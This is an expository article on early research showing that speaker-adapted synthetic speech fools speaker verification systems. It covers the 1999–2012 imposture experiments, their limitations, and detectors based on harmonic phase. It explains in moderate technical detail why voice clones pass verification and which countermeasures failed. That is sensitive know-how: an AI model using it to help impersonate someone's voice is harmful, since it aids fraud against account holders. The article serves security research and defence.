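# Junichi Yamagishi and the early evidence that synthetic speech fools speaker verification

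## How voice identity checks and adapted synthetic voices worked before 2010

Speaker verification checks, from a voice sample, whether a person is who they claim to be. A telephone or online service can use it to control access to an account, and forensic examiners have applied it to recordings. Text-to-speech synthesis, which turns written text into speech, is a separate branch of speech engineering. For a long time, designers of verification systems did not worry about synthetic speech because it sounded artificial and imitated particular people poorly.

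Between 2010 and 2012, a group led by Phillip De Leon of New Mexico State University tested whether synthetic voices could fool speaker verification systems. The group included Michael Pucher of the Telecommunications Research Center Vienna and Junichi Yamagishi of the University of Edinburgh, a synthesis researcher who had developed much of the technique for making a synthetic voice resemble a chosen person. They built hundreds of such voices, and the verifiers accepted most of them. The way verifiers score a voice explains much of this result, and a Japanese group had seen a similar one in 1999.

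### From enrolment to decision

A verifier works on very short slices of sound. In *Evaluation of the Vulnerability of Speaker Verification to Synthetic Speech* (2010), De Leon, Pucher and Yamagishi used 25-millisecond slices, one starting every 10 milliseconds, and turned each into 32 numbers. Fifteen are mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which summarise the shape of the sound spectrum on a frequency scale modelled on human hearing. Another fifteen measure how the MFCCs are changing, and the last two give the loudness of the slice and how the loudness is changing. The shape of the spectrum depends on the sound being spoken and on the speaker's vocal tract, so it carries information about identity.

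Before anyone enrols, engineers pool slices from many speakers and fit a Gaussian mixture model to them. The model is a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions (1,024 of them in the 2010 system), each covering one region of the sounds that people make. It describes speech in general and is called the universal background model, or UBM. When a customer enrols, the system copies the UBM and moves the centres of the bell curves towards the customer's own speech, using a method called maximum a posteriori (MAP) adaptation. Centres with many of the customer's slices nearby move a long way, and those with few hardly move. The weights and widths of the curves stay the same. The whole system is called GMM-UBM.

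At the moment of decision the system has a test recording X and a claimed identity. It computes a log-likelihood ratio:

Λ(X) = log p(X | claimed speaker) − log p(X | background)

Each term is an average over all the slices in the recording. The system accepts the claim if Λ(X) is at least a threshold θ and otherwise rejects it. A raw likelihood varies with the sentence and the microphone, but subtracting one term from the other cancels much of that variation because it affects both alike.

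Suppose, with invented figures, that a recording has only three slices. Their log-likelihoods are −40, −42 and −38 under the claimed speaker's model, an average of −40, and −43, −42 and −41 under the background model, an average of −42. Then Λ = −40 − (−42) = 2, which means that a typical slice is about seven times as likely under the claimed speaker's model as under the background model. With θ = 1, the system accepts. A second caller who averages −44 under the claimed speaker's model and −43.5 under the background model gets Λ = −0.5, and the system rejects the call. A real test of 30 seconds would have about 3,000 slices, but the arithmetic is the same. The calculation doesn't take into account whether a person or a computer made the sound, so anything that produces slices close enough to the claimed speaker's will pass.

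The false acceptance rate is the share of false claims that the system accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of true claims that it rejects. Raising the threshold θ lowers the first and raises the second. To compare systems with a single number, researchers usually report the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the two are equal. By 2010 GMM-UBM systems had reached EERs of 0.1% on TIMIT, a set of near-ideal recordings, and about 12% on the much harder recordings of a 2002 evaluation by the US standards agency NIST. Both figures measure how well a system tells people apart. In most such research the impostors were other speakers talking in their own voices, "human impostors without malice" in the words of the 1999 Japanese study.

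*Evaluation of Speaker Verification Security and Detection of HMM-based Synthetic Speech*, a later journal article by De Leon, Pucher and colleagues, also tested a verifier that uses a support vector machine (SVM), a method for finding the boundary that best separates two classes. The verifier starts with the same adapted model, rescales the centres of all the bell curves and stacks them into one long list, a "supervector". With the article's 512 curves and 32 numbers per slice, the list has 16,384 entries. In training, the customer's supervectors get the label +1 and everybody else's get −1, and the SVM learns a linear boundary between them. A test recording goes through the same steps, and the system accepts the claim if the result lies on the customer's side of the boundary. The decision rule differs from the GMM-UBM's, but both verifiers use the same spectral summary, so there was little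 reason to expect an SVM to resist a good imitation of the spectrum.

### Why a random sentence stops a recording but not a synthesizer

The simplest way to cheat a voice check is to record the customer and play the recording back. The standard defence in 2010 was the text prompt, where the system picks a random sentence and asks the caller to say it. Even an attacker with hours of the customer's recorded speech will almost certainly not have that sentence, and a second check, which compares the caller's words with the prompt, catches a recording of a different sentence.

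The prompt gives no protection against a text-to-speech system, because the attacker can type in the requested sentence and play the result. The only difficulty is obtaining a synthesizer with the target speaker's voice, which was a serious obstacle for most of the field's history.

Commercial synthesizers mostly worked by unit selection. They stored many recordings of one speaker, cut them into pieces and joined suitable pieces into new sentences. Such a system can only play back sounds the speaker has recorded, so the recordings have to cover a huge variety of sound combinations. De Leon and colleagues put the minimum at an hour of speech read from a carefully prepared transcript, and therefore thought impostors were unlikely to use unit selection. In a 2014 interview in the magazine of the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo, Yamagishi said that high quality required ten to several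 hundred hours, and recalled a project in which recording 100 hours took as much as a year.

### Building a voice from an average

The alternative was to generate speech from hidden Markov models (HMMs), statistical models of how speech changes over time. A phoneme's model is a short chain of states, each with a probability distribution over sound parameters. The system used in the 2010 tests, part of a family called HTS, made a targeted voice in four steps.

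First the engineers train an average voice on recordings of many speakers. From each recording they extract 39 numbers for the spectrum, one for pitch and five for how noisy the voice is in different frequency bands. They then fit models for each phoneme in its context, because a "u" sounds different after an "s" than it does elsewhere. There are far more possible contexts than recorded examples, so a decision tree groups similar contexts and lets them share parameters. The models also include how long each sound lasts. Speaker-adaptive training keeps the differences between speakers from blurring the average.

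The system next adapts the average voice to the target speaker by estimating a transformation that moves it towards a small sample of the target's speech, rather than building the target's models from scratch. In its basic form, this replaces each average vector μ with Aμ + b, where the matrix A and the vector b are the same for a whole group of sounds. In a 2014 public lecture, *自分の声でコミュニケーション！* ("Communicating in your own voice!"), Yamagishi illustrated the idea with two such groups, each shifting as a block. Sharing a transformation reduces the amount of speech needed, because a transformation estimated from some of the vowels in a group also moves the vowels that the target never uttered. The average voice already captures how sounds run into one another, learned from other speakers, so a few minutes of the target's speech are enough to estimate how the target's voice differs from the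 average.

To speak a sentence, the system strings together the adapted models for its phonemes and computes the most probable sequence of sound parameters. If the models described only the parameters' values, the most probable value in each state would be that state's average, and the parameters would stay constant within a state and then jump at the next one. The models therefore also describe how fast the parameters change, and the system produces a smooth sequence by taking both descriptions into account. The result is often too smooth, so later systems added a term for "global variance" that restores a more natural amount of variation over the sentence.

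The last component is the vocoder, which turns the parameters into a waveform. It mixes regular pulses, which imitate the vocal cords, with filtered noise, which imitates breath. It then passes this source signal through a filter that imposes the computed spectrum. The HTS system used a vocoder called STRAIGHT.

Adapted synthesis is convenient for an attacker because the synthesizer learns a target voice in much the same way that a GMM-UBM verifier enrols a customer, by shifting a general model towards a sample of the person's speech. Both systems also describe a voice mainly by its short-term spectrum, though in different units.

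### The first attacks, 1999 and 2000

In *On the Security of HMM-Based Speaker Verification Systems Against Imposture Using Synthetic Speech* (1999), Masuko, Hitotsumatsu and colleagues tried this attack with a much cruder synthesizer. Other researchers had already reported attacks with converted speech, in which software alters one person's recording to sound like someone else, but Masuko and colleagues wrote that nobody had considered fully synthetic speech. They took recordings of 20 Japanese men, enrolled ten as customers and used the other ten as impostors. Each man had read 150 sentences. The researchers used 50 to train the verifier and set a threshold for each customer, 50 for the synthesizer, and 50 for the tests.

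The verifier was an HMM system with text prompts. It accepted none of the human impostors but rejected 7.2% or 9.8% of true claims, depending on the version. The researchers then built a synthesizer for each customer from one, three or five sentences, filling in missing phonemes with general models trained on the ten impostors. The acceptance rate for synthetic speech reached over 70% with a single sentence from the customer.

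The synthetic voice that fooled the verifier had no pitch. The vocoder used white noise as its source for every sound, even voiced ones, so the output would have resembled a whisper. Nobody would mistake that for a customer talking normally, but the verifier measured only the spectrum. The researchers also removed the constraint on rates of change, which made the speech sound much worse, but the verifier still accepted it. As a control, they tested speech from the general models alone, with no data from the customer, and its acceptance rate was 0%. The verifier was therefore responding to the customer's voice characteristics rather than accepting all synthetic speech.

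There is reason to discount the figure somewhat, since the test included only ten customers and the authors conceded that their conditions might be unrealistic. The verifier and the synthesizer shared the same phoneme set and used the same phoneme sequence for each sentence. But the scores of synthetic and genuine speech overlapped so much that no threshold would have separated them well. The authors suggested that pitch and phoneme length might help tell the two apart.

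A year later, Masuko, Tokuda and Kobayashi tested the first of these in *Imposture Using Synthetic Speech Against Speaker Verification Based on Spectrum and Pitch* (2000), adding a model of pitch to both the verifier and the synthesizer. This time there were six men and four women, all customers, and each also acted as an impostor against the others. The verifier and the synthesizer each had two versions, a simple one with a single model per phoneme and a contextual one that took account of neighbouring sounds and stress. The synthesizer was trained on 50 sentences per customer. The table gives the equal error rates (EER) in per cent. For the synthetic voices, the EER is the error rate at the setting where the verifier accepts the imitation as often as it rejects the real customer.

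| Source of the false claim | Verifier without pitch, simple | Verifier without pitch, contextual | Verifier with pitch, simple | Verifier with pitch, contextual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human impostors | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Synthetic, no pitch, simple | 82.0 | 37.8 | 36.0 | 13.4 |
| Synthetic, no pitch, contextual | 71.4 | 53.8 | 29.6 | 17.4 |
| Synthetic, with pitch, simple | 84.8 | 40.4 | 87.0 | 32.0 |
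| Synthetic, with pitch, contextual | 77.6 | 54.6 | 76.4 | 55.6 |

Checking pitch helped against the whispering synthesizer, but the lowest EER was still 13.4%, far worse than for human impostors. Most of the benefit disappeared once the synthesizer also had pitch. An EER above 50% means that the imitation typically scored higher than the customer did. One reason may be that both machines modelled pitch in the same way, and the authors acknowledged that the set-up might be slightly biased against the verifier. With less training data, the attack was less effective but still sometimes worked. Against the strongest verifier, a contextual voice with pitch had an EER of 20.0% after five training sentences and 11.8% after three.

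Later papers simplify these results a little. De Leon and colleagues wrote that the improved verifier cut false acceptance of synthetic speech to 32% but raised human false acceptances to 1.8%. Both numbers are equal error rates from the last column of the table, and the 32% is for the simple synthesizer. The contextual synthesizer reached 55.6% against the same verifier. De Leon and colleagues also described the 1999 test as having 20 synthetic voices, but the original study imitated only its ten customers.

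### Yamagishi and the cheap synthetic voice

Masuko worked in the Interdisciplinary Graduate School of Science and Engineering at the Tokyo Institute of Technology. Yamagishi received a doctorate from the same school in March 2006, with a thesis that "pioneered speaker-adaptive speech synthesis", according to the Yamagishi Lab's *Junichi Yamagishi* page. Yamagishi then spent a year as a research fellow in Japan and six years at Edinburgh, from April 2007 to March 2013, according to a career summary from the National Institute of Informatics (2016).

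Much of the Edinburgh work went into making adaptation work with little speech and poor data. In 2008 an HTS system trained on one hour of speech tied for first place in both naturalness and intelligibility at the Blizzard Challenge, a regular comparison of synthesizers. Yamagishi and colleagues then built voices in bulk from collections that other researchers had recorded for speech recognition. In their 2010 slides, De Leon, Pucher and Yamagishi gave the total as 2,000 voices and said a new one needed three minutes of speech. One purpose was to let people with motor neurone disease record a sample soon after diagnosis and later use a communication aid that spoke in something like their own voice.

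The same slides include synthetic samples of George W. Bush and Queen Elizabeth II, made by adapting the system to their podcasts. Adaptation could handle the background noise and varying microphones of recordings from the internet, and it no longer needed a transcript. The slides list these improvements under the heading "Why do we revisit this issue?", along with the consequence that an attacker could now build a target's voice automatically from any audio they could get.

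In a July 2025 lecture, *音声生成AI・ボイスクローンの悪用対策* ("Countering the misuse of speech-generating AI and voice clones"), Yamagishi (2025) said the realisation that voice clones could be used for attacks came during the Edinburgh years, 2011 to 2013, but gave little detail about how it came about. Those dates must be approximate, since the group was already presenting its attack experiments in 2010.

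## The imposture experiments of 2010–2012

De Leon, Yamagishi and their co-authors published four attack experiments between March 2010 and October 2012. Each followed much the same procedure. They enrolled real speakers in a verifier and built a synthetic voice for each one from other recordings of that person. They then gave the verifier speech in that voice, along with the real speaker's name. They called this a matched claim. An attacker would have no reason to make any other kind of claim, so the main result of each experiment is the share of matched claims that the verifier accepted.

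### Nine Austrian speakers

For *Revisiting the Security of Speaker Verification Systems Against Imposture Using Synthetic Speech* (2010), De Leon, Apsingekar and colleagues recorded ten Austrians speaking German in near-ideal conditions. They trained the synthesizer on one person, because ten speakers were too few to train an average voice, and adapted that voice to the other nine. They made three synthetic versions of each target's voice, using 19, 38 and 76 seconds of speech. They tested a GMM-UBM verifier with 256 Gaussian components and an SVM verifier built on the same models, using 44 seconds of each target's speech for enrolment and 11 seconds for testing.

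Neither verifier made a mistake on human speech. Both accepted all 27 synthetic voices when the claimed identity was the person being imitated, including the nine voices made from 19 seconds of speech. Both rejected the same voices when the claimed identity was someone else.

Nine targets are a small sample. If verifiers accepted only 72% of such voices in the long run, they would still accept all nine about one time in twenty. The three versions of each voice imitate the same person, so counting 27 voices instead of nine adds little evidence. The test was probably also lenient, because the threshold only had to keep nine people apart.

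### 283 newspaper readers

A larger test needed recordings of hundreds of speakers, with enough speech from each to build a synthetic voice, enrol the speaker and leave some for testing. Few collections met both requirements. The group chose the Wall Street Journal (WSJ) corpus, in which people read newspaper text aloud, although verification researchers did not normally use it. Its standard training set has 81 hours of speech from 284 speakers, one of whom the researchers dropped because of a recording problem.

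For the experiment they presented at Odyssey, a speaker recognition workshop, De Leon and colleagues divided the material into three sets, each with different recordings of the same 283 people. They used set A, which had between 73 seconds and 27 minutes of speech per speaker, to train the average voice and adapt it to each person. They used about 180 seconds per speaker from set B to train the verifier's background model and enrol speakers. Set C supplied about 30 seconds of human test speech per speaker.

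The GMM-UBM verifier had an EER of 0.4% on human speech. The researchers kept the same threshold and scored each of the 283 synthetic voices against all 283 enrolled speakers, a total of 80,089 trials. The verifier accepted 254 of the 283 matched claims, or 89.8%.

The sampling error of that figure is fairly small. If the voices are treated as independent draws, the standard error is √(0.898 × 0.102 / 283) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from about 86% to 93%. This interval accounts only for chance in which people were in the corpus. A different microphone, synthesizer or verifier could change the result by much more.

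In *Detection of synthetic speech for the problem of imposture*, De Leon, Hernaez and colleagues (2011) added an SVM verifier and cut the enrolment speech to about 90 seconds. In their 2012 journal article, De Leon and colleagues tested both verifiers again on the same 283 speakers. The percentages they reported correspond to 242 and 230 accepted voices.

| Test | Targets | Speech behind each synthetic voice | Enrolment and test speech | Verifier | Errors on human speech | Matched claims accepted |
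| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Austrian German, 2010 | 9 | 19, 38 or 76 s | 44 s and 11 s | GMM-UBM | none | 27 of 27 (100%) |
| Austrian German, 2010 | 9 | 19, 38 or 76 s | 44 s and 11 s | SVM | none | 27 of 27 (100%) |
| WSJ, 2010 | 283 | 73 s to 27 min | 180 s and 30 s | GMM-UBM | EER 0.4% | 254 of 283 (89.8%) |
| WSJ, 2011 | 283 | varied | 90 s and 30 s | GMM-UBM | EER 0.35% | 259 of 283 (91.5%) |
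| WSJ, 2011 | 283 | varied | 90 s and 30 s | SVM | EER 0.35% | 271 of 283 (95.8%) |
| WSJ, 2012 | 283 | 73 s to 27 min | 90 s and 30 s | GMM-UBM | EER 0.284% | 242 of 283 (85.5%) |
| WSJ, 2012 | 283 | 73 s to 27 min | 90 s and 30 s | SVM | EER 0.002% | 230 of 283 (81.3%) |

The GMM-UBM error rates on human speech, 0.4%, 0.35% and 0.284%, differ little, since each amounts to about one wrongly rejected speaker out of 283 (0.35%).

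The SVM verifier accepted 12 more synthetic voices than the GMM-UBM verifier in 2011, but 12 fewer in 2012. The 2011 paper noted that the SVM was easier to fool even though the two were equally accurate on human speech. The 2012 article does not comment on the reversal.

A change of threshold may be part of the reason. In 2011 the researchers set the GMM-UBM's threshold at its EER point but left the SVM's at zero, its natural boundary. In 2012 they set both at the EER point. If the SVM's EER point was above zero, this change made the SVM stricter, which would explain at least some of its drop from 271 voices to 230. But the GMM-UBM also dropped, from 259 to 242, under the same threshold rule, so something else in the set-up must have changed. One candidate is feature warping, a way of evening out recording differences, which the 2012 article describes and the 2011 paper does not mention.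 Because the cause is unknown, these results are poor evidence that either type of verifier is safer than the other.

### Why a stricter threshold does not help

Raising the threshold works against human impostors because they score far below real speakers. It is much less effective against synthetic voices making matched claims, because their scores overlap with those of real speakers. In the Austrian test, the two sets of scores had nearly the same mean and variance. The WSJ scores also overlapped heavily.

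Raising the acceptance threshold to stop synthetic imitations also turns away real customers, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, and that they average 10 for customers, 8 for synthetic imitations of them and −5 for human impostors. With a threshold of 4, the system accepts 98% of customers and 0.1% of human impostors, which looks excellent, but it also accepts 91% of the imitations. Raising the threshold to 8 stops half of the imitations but turns away a quarter of the customers. A threshold of 13 lets through only 5% of the imitations but accepts only 16% of the customers.

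Score normalisation, another standard tool, rescales a score by comparing it with the scores of other speakers. It can correct for a recording that scores unusually high or low against everybody. A good imitation scores high against only one person, as the real customer does, so normalisation has little to correct. According to the Odyssey slides, the verifiers in the Austrian test already used score normalisation and accepted every matched claim.

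In 2010 the group wrote that thresholds and normalisation were "unlikely" to separate real from synthetic speakers, and in 2011 and 2012 that these methods "cannot" do so. None of the papers gives acceptance rates at a second threshold, so the argument depends on the plotted distributions, which did not overlap completely. In 2012 the SVM accepted all 283 true claims but rejected 53 synthetic voices, so some imitations scored lower than every real speaker. A carefully placed threshold might have stopped somewhat more of them without rejecting any real speakers in these recordings. This would be harder on ordinary telephone calls, where customers' own scores vary more.

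### Why an artificial-sounding voice passes

De Leon and colleagues reported in 2011 that listeners in informal tests could "easily and consistently" recognise the voices as synthetic. In *Thousands of Voices for HMM-Based Speech Synthesis* (2010), Yamagishi, Usabaev and colleagues ran formal listening tests on voices from the older part of the WSJ corpus. A voice adapted to one male speaker with minutes rather than hours of speech had a median naturalness score of only 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5.

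Part of the explanation is that a verifier's score is an average over short slices of a recording, each described by 32 numbers. Shuffling these sets of numbers would not change the GMM-UBM score. Each set covers too short a moment to capture the rhythm of a sentence, and the numbers don't include pitch. The verifier therefore lacks the information a listener uses to notice an odd melody or rhythm.

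*Speaker Recognition Anti-Spoofing*, a later review by Evans, Kinnunen, Yamagishi, De Leon and colleagues, adds that verifiers are especially vulnerable when the synthesizer represents speech with features similar to their own. In these experiments, the synthesizer and the verifier both used mel-cepstral coefficients. The review also calls verifiers "deaf" to obvious flaws in converted speech.

The audible flaws that the verifiers missed are harder to identify. In *Combining Statistical Parameteric Speech Synthesis and Unit-Selection for Automatic Voice Cloning*, Aylett and Yamagishi describe a buzz from the vocoder and a dull or repetitive speech melody in this type of synthesizer. Fifteen coefficients give only a coarse outline of the spectrum, so they probably smooth away much of the fine detail that makes a voice buzz. The 32 numbers do not represent the melody.

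This account is partly inference, because none of the four experiments varied one property of a synthetic voice at a time to see whether the score changed. According to the Odyssey paper, it was not yet clear which cues revealed that the voices were synthetic. The best direct support is still the 1999 experiment by Masuko and colleagues, in which a verifier accepted voices that had no pitch.

### The podcast scenario

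In the Odyssey talk, De Leon and colleagues described how such an attack might work outside the laboratory. The attacker collects the target's speech from broadcasts, podcasts, lectures or telephone calls and uses it to adapt a synthesizer in advance, so that it can produce whatever sentence the verifier prompts. The podcast voices of George W. Bush and Queen Elizabeth II showed that this preparation was feasible.

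The slides include no acceptance rate for either voice. The talk's 90% figure comes entirely from the WSJ readers, whose synthetic voices and enrolments drew on the same collection of recordings. The presenters concluded that podcast speech could be used for imposture, which was a reasonable extrapolation, but they had not measured it.

Aylett and Yamagishi had built an earlier Bush voice from web audio, which took considerable labour. They selected 257 minutes of speech, avoiding applause, music, hesitations and poor-quality files, and had all of it transcribed by hand. They then made voices from 10, 40 and 210 minutes of speech and asked 23 people to rate how natural each sounded reading the opening of "The Emperor's New Clothes". The adapted HMM voice did best, even with ten minutes of speech. They did not test it on a speaker verifier. By 2010 adaptation no longer needed a transcript,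 but the Odyssey slides do not show how much selection went into the podcast voices.

### How far the design favoured the attacker

The acceptance rates come from conditions that differ from a real attack in several ways, some of which made the attack easier.

On a 2002 set of mobile-phone recordings, the 2011 verifiers had EERs of 11.3% and 11.7%, more than thirty times their error rate on WSJ speech. The researchers called the WSJ figure "unrealistically low". They had chosen clean speech because they wanted results for ideal conditions and, they argued, noise would mask the differences between real and synthetic speech. In their Odyssey slides, they added that they did not want to build synthesizers from the usual verification recordings, which are noisy and cover a narrow range of frequencies. They also described the WSJ recordings there as "not perfectly clean" and more realistic, which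 is fair only in comparison with the Austrian recordings. Noise makes the verifier less accurate but also gives the synthesizer worse material to learn from, so its effect on the acceptance rate is hard to predict.

The synthesizer and the verifier were trained on different sentences from each person, but all the sentences came from the same corpus, so a synthetic voice could reproduce the sound of the target's microphone and room as well as the target's speech. When Yamagishi and colleagues mapped 120 synthetic voices from the older part of the corpus by acoustic distance, the voices clustered by the laboratory that had made the recordings, and they differed more between laboratories than between speakers.

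That probably raised the scores of the synthetic voices, but it cannot fully explain them, because many of the human impostors had recorded in the same laboratory as the person they claimed to be, and the verifier rejected almost all of them. The researchers said in 2010 that they had used a single corpus to avoid the side effects of mixing two. In 2011 they wrote that the synthesizer and the verifier should use different corpora, but that they had limited access to suitable ones. The 2012 article left this change for future work.

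A verifier's background model should be trained on people other than its customers. The 2011 and 2012 papers acknowledge that theirs was trained on the target speakers, but give no separate reason. Each of the 283 people contributed only a small share of the model, and that share would have affected the scores of real and synthetic speech in similar ways. The synthesizer's average voice is a more serious concern, because in the WSJ tests the researchers trained it on the same 283 people. A real attacker would normally start from a voice trained without the target's speech. The researchers had avoided this overlap in the Austrian test, where they kept the synthesizer's starting speaker out of the verifier because the two models would be unlikely to share speakers in practice.

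In *Performance of I-Vector Speaker Verification and the Detection of Synthetic Speech*, McClanahan, Stewart and De Leon later trained the background model on separate recordings and found an acceptance rate of 22.9%. They also used a newer type of verifier, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the change to the background model.

The researchers admitted that some targets had supplied more speech than an attacker could practically collect. They used it all, hoping to learn how the amount affected the attack. The Odyssey paper divides the speakers into ten groups by amount of speech, with averages from 3.4 to 22.1 minutes, only one of them below eight minutes. However, it uses these groups to compare how well a speech recogniser could transcribe the voices, and none of the WSJ papers breaks down the acceptance rate by amount of speech. The only evidence on very short samples is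 therefore the Austrian test, where 19 seconds was enough for nine people. The WSJ results do not show that 19 seconds, or even three minutes, would usually be enough among hundreds of speakers.

The researchers attacked verifiers they had built themselves. In 2010 they justified using a GMM-UBM by noting that such systems were still dominant in practice, but a commercial service might have added other checks. None of the four papers describes sending the synthetic speech through a loudspeaker or a telephone line. There was little evidence from outside the group. Evans and colleagues mention an attack on BATVOX, a forensic verification tool, with similar findings. In *Synthetic voice forgery in the forensic context*, Galou and Chollet (2011) reported a successful attack from a single synthetic trial and called their work very preliminary.

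Such an attack also took skill. Evans and colleagues noted that commercial synthesizers did not yet let users adapt a voice to a chosen person, and rated the attack's accessibility as medium at the time but high in the future. They thought the danger from unskilled attackers was "arguably overestimated", and asked for risk assessments that considered an attack's difficulty as well as its success rate.

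## The first detectors and where they failed

Verification scores could not separate customers from good imitations of them, so De Leon and colleagues looked for a second test that would distinguish human speech from synthetic speech, regardless of whose voice it was. They tried three synthetic speech detectors in 2010, and none worked reliably. A fourth, based on a property of sound that synthesizers usually discard, worked almost perfectly in their tests, but only when they trained it on the type of vocoder the attacker used.

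### Three methods that failed

One idea was to ask the caller to say the same sentence twice. People never repeat a sentence exactly, but an HMM synthesizer generates the most probable output for a text, so it produces the same result every time. De Leon and colleagues aligned pairs of utterances with dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses one recording to match the other, and measured the remaining distance between their MFCCs. Among the nine Austrian speakers, repeated synthetic phrases were more alike than repeated human ones, even when the researchers varied the context and speaking rate. They published no error rate for this method, and in 2011 they reported that it had failed to detect synthetic speech consistently.

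The group also tried speech recognition as a detector, expecting a recogniser trained on human speech to make more mistakes on synthetic speech, and in the Austrian test it did. Choosing among 91 possible sentences, the recogniser got 9.5% of the words wrong in human speech, compared with 11.6% in synthetic speech made from 76 seconds of the target's speech, 14.4% from 38 seconds and 26.5% from 19 seconds.

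De Leon and colleagues found the opposite on the WSJ recordings, where most synthetic voices were made from many minutes of speech. With one set of permitted sentences, the word error rate was 3.05% for synthetic speech and 9.55% for human speech. With a larger set, the rates were 5.50% and 13.91%. Synthetic speech was probably easier to recognise because an adapted voice pronounces each sound close to its statistical average. The method could therefore catch only an attacker who had very little of the target's speech, about 30 seconds by the researchers' estimate.

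The remaining method was older. Satoh, Masuko and colleagues (2001), in *A robust speaker verification system against imposture*, had measured how much the log-likelihood under the claimed speaker's model changes from each slice of sound to the next:

average change = mean of |log p(xₙ | claimed speaker) − log p(xₙ₋₁ | claimed speaker)|

Satoh and colleagues classed a recording as synthetic if the average change in log-likelihood between successive slices of speech fell below a threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that four slices of human speech have log-likelihoods of −40, −44, −39 and −42. The changes are 4, 5 and 3, an average of 4. A synthesizer's smoother output might give −40, −41, −40 and −42, an average change of about 1.3. The team reported that this method drastically reduced false acceptances of synthetic speech with little effect on human speakers.

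By 2010 the method no longer worked. When De Leon and colleagues applied it to the 283 WSJ speakers, the values for human and synthetic speech overlapped heavily. They attributed the overlap to the newer synthesizer's global variance term, which counteracts the smoothing.

An attacker could make detection harder still by switching off the synthesizer's adaptation of sound lengths to the target, since verifiers generally ignore timing. When the researchers switched off this normally active step, the likelihood changes moved closer to those of human speech, and the recogniser's error rate with the smaller set of sentences fell from 3.05% to 2.01%. The group outlined two systems that combined speech recognition with either repeated sentences or likelihood changes. They gave no accuracy for either, and said only that the combinations detected some synthetic speech under certain conditions.

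### The phase that vocoders discard

A vowel or other voiced sound is largely a sum of waves called harmonics, whose frequencies are multiples of a fundamental frequency. Each harmonic has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position within its cycle at a given moment). Changing the phases alters the shape of the waveform but not the amplitude of each harmonic.

Human hearing is relatively insensitive to phase, so vocoders usually discard the natural phases for simplicity. Many replace them with a "minimum phase" calculated from the amplitudes alone. MFCCs also leave out phase, so a verifier that relies on them cannot detect the substitution.

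Listeners can sometimes hear when the phase of speech has been altered. In *Perceptual Importance of the Phase Related Information in Speech* (2012), Saratxaga, Hernaez and colleagues asked 19 people, most of them experts, to compare recordings with natural and altered phases over headphones. The listeners correctly identified 75.8% of the altered recordings, and rated the effect of minimum phase as noticeable but mostly not annoying. The researchers used sentences with only voiced sounds to make the differences as easy to hear as possible, so the effect would probably be weaker in everyday speech.

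A detector cannot simply compare raw phases, because a wave's phase changes continuously and any measurement depends on when it is taken. For harmonic number k, the phase at time t is

Φₖ(t) = 2πkF₀t + θₖ

where F₀ is the fundamental frequency and θₖ is the harmonic's phase at time zero. Relative phase shift (RPS) removes the dependence on time by using the fundamental as a clock:

RPSₖ = Φₖ(t) − kΦ₁(t)

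The term 2πkF₀t appears in both parts and cancels, leaving θₖ − kθ₁.

Suppose a voice has a 100 Hz fundamental that starts at phase zero and a third harmonic offset by 0.5 radians. After one millisecond, the fundamental's phase is 2π × 100 × 0.001 = 0.628 radians, and the third harmonic's is 3 × 0.628 + 0.5 = 2.385. The relative phase shift (RPS) is 2.385 − 3 × 0.628 = 0.5. After two milliseconds, the phases are 1.257 and 4.270, and the RPS is still 0.5. It stays constant as long as the waveform keeps its shape, so a detector can measure it at any instant without first finding a particular point in the cycle.

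### From phase to a decision

RPS values need further processing before a statistical model can use them. Saratxaga, Hernáez and colleagues, in *Using Harmonic Phase Information to Improve ASR Rate* (2010), had worked out the steps for speech recognition, where adding phase to MFCCs reduced word errors by 12% to 23%. The detector applies a version of them every 10 milliseconds:

1. Keep only the voiced parts of the recording. A sound such as "s" has no fundamental to measure the other phases against.
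2. Unwrap the RPS values. Phase is an angle, so a value that falls below −π reappears near π, which creates a false jump in the curve across the harmonics. Adding or subtracting 2π removes the jump.
3. Take the slope of the curve from one harmonic to the next. Unwrapping can produce very different curves from similar sounds because each correction shifts every later value. The slopes remain similar.
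4. Pass the slopes through 32 filters covering 0 to 4 kHz. A voice at 100 Hz has 40 harmonics in that range and a voice at 200 Hz has 20, but the filters always produce 32 numbers.
5. Remove the average slope and store it separately, then compress the rest into 20 numbers with a discrete cosine transform. With the average slope, this gives 21 features.

The recordings must also have the same polarity. Some recording equipment inverts the waveform, which adds π to every phase. This changes RPSₖ by π − kπ, so the values for even-numbered harmonics shift by half a cycle and those for odd-numbered harmonics stay the same. Saratxaga and colleagues detected and corrected the polarity of each recording before measuring phase.

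The detector has two Gaussian mixture models for each enrolled person, one for the RPS features of that person's human speech and one for those of synthetic speech in the same voice. Each has 32 components. When the verifier accepts a claim, the detector computes

Λ_RPS(Y) = log p(Y | human model) − log p(Y | synthetic model)

where Y is the sequence of RPS features. It classifies the speech as human if the result is above zero. It does not need to examine claims that the verifier has already rejected.

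### Success with the same vocoder

In their first test of this detector, De Leon and colleagues trained it on ten seconds of voiced speech per speaker. It correctly classified 88% of synthetic speech and 95% of human speech.

In their 2012 journal article, De Leon and colleagues reported 100% accuracy on both. A detector that missed 1% of such voices in the long run would still have about a 6% chance of catching all 283. The larger difficulty was that the researchers had built a synthetic voice for every enrolled person to train the synthetic models, and a real service would have to do the same for each new customer.

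The researchers therefore tried transcoded speech as a substitute for text-to-speech when preparing the detector. They analysed each person's human recordings with the STRAIGHT vocoder and rebuilt the waveform from the resulting parameters. The words, timing and voice still came from the human speaker, but the rebuilt sound carried the vocoder's artificial phases. A service could therefore prepare its detector without a text-to-speech system, using only human recordings. Detection of actual text-to-speech fell to 90.1%, while accuracy on human speech remained 100%. Raising the detector's threshold from zero to 1.65 brought both to 97.17%, or 275 of the 283 speakers. That figure is probably a little optimistic, since the researchers seem to have chosen the threshold using the test scores themselves.

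The table shows acceptance rates for the whole system, in per cent.

| Detector after the verifier | Real customers, GMM-UBM | Real customers, SVM | Synthetic voices, GMM-UBM | Synthetic voices, SVM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.7 | 100 | 85.5 | 81.3 |
| Trained on synthetic voices of every customer | 99.6 | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained on transcoded speech, threshold zero | 99.6 | 100 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
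| Trained on transcoded speech, threshold 1.65 | 96.8 | 97.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

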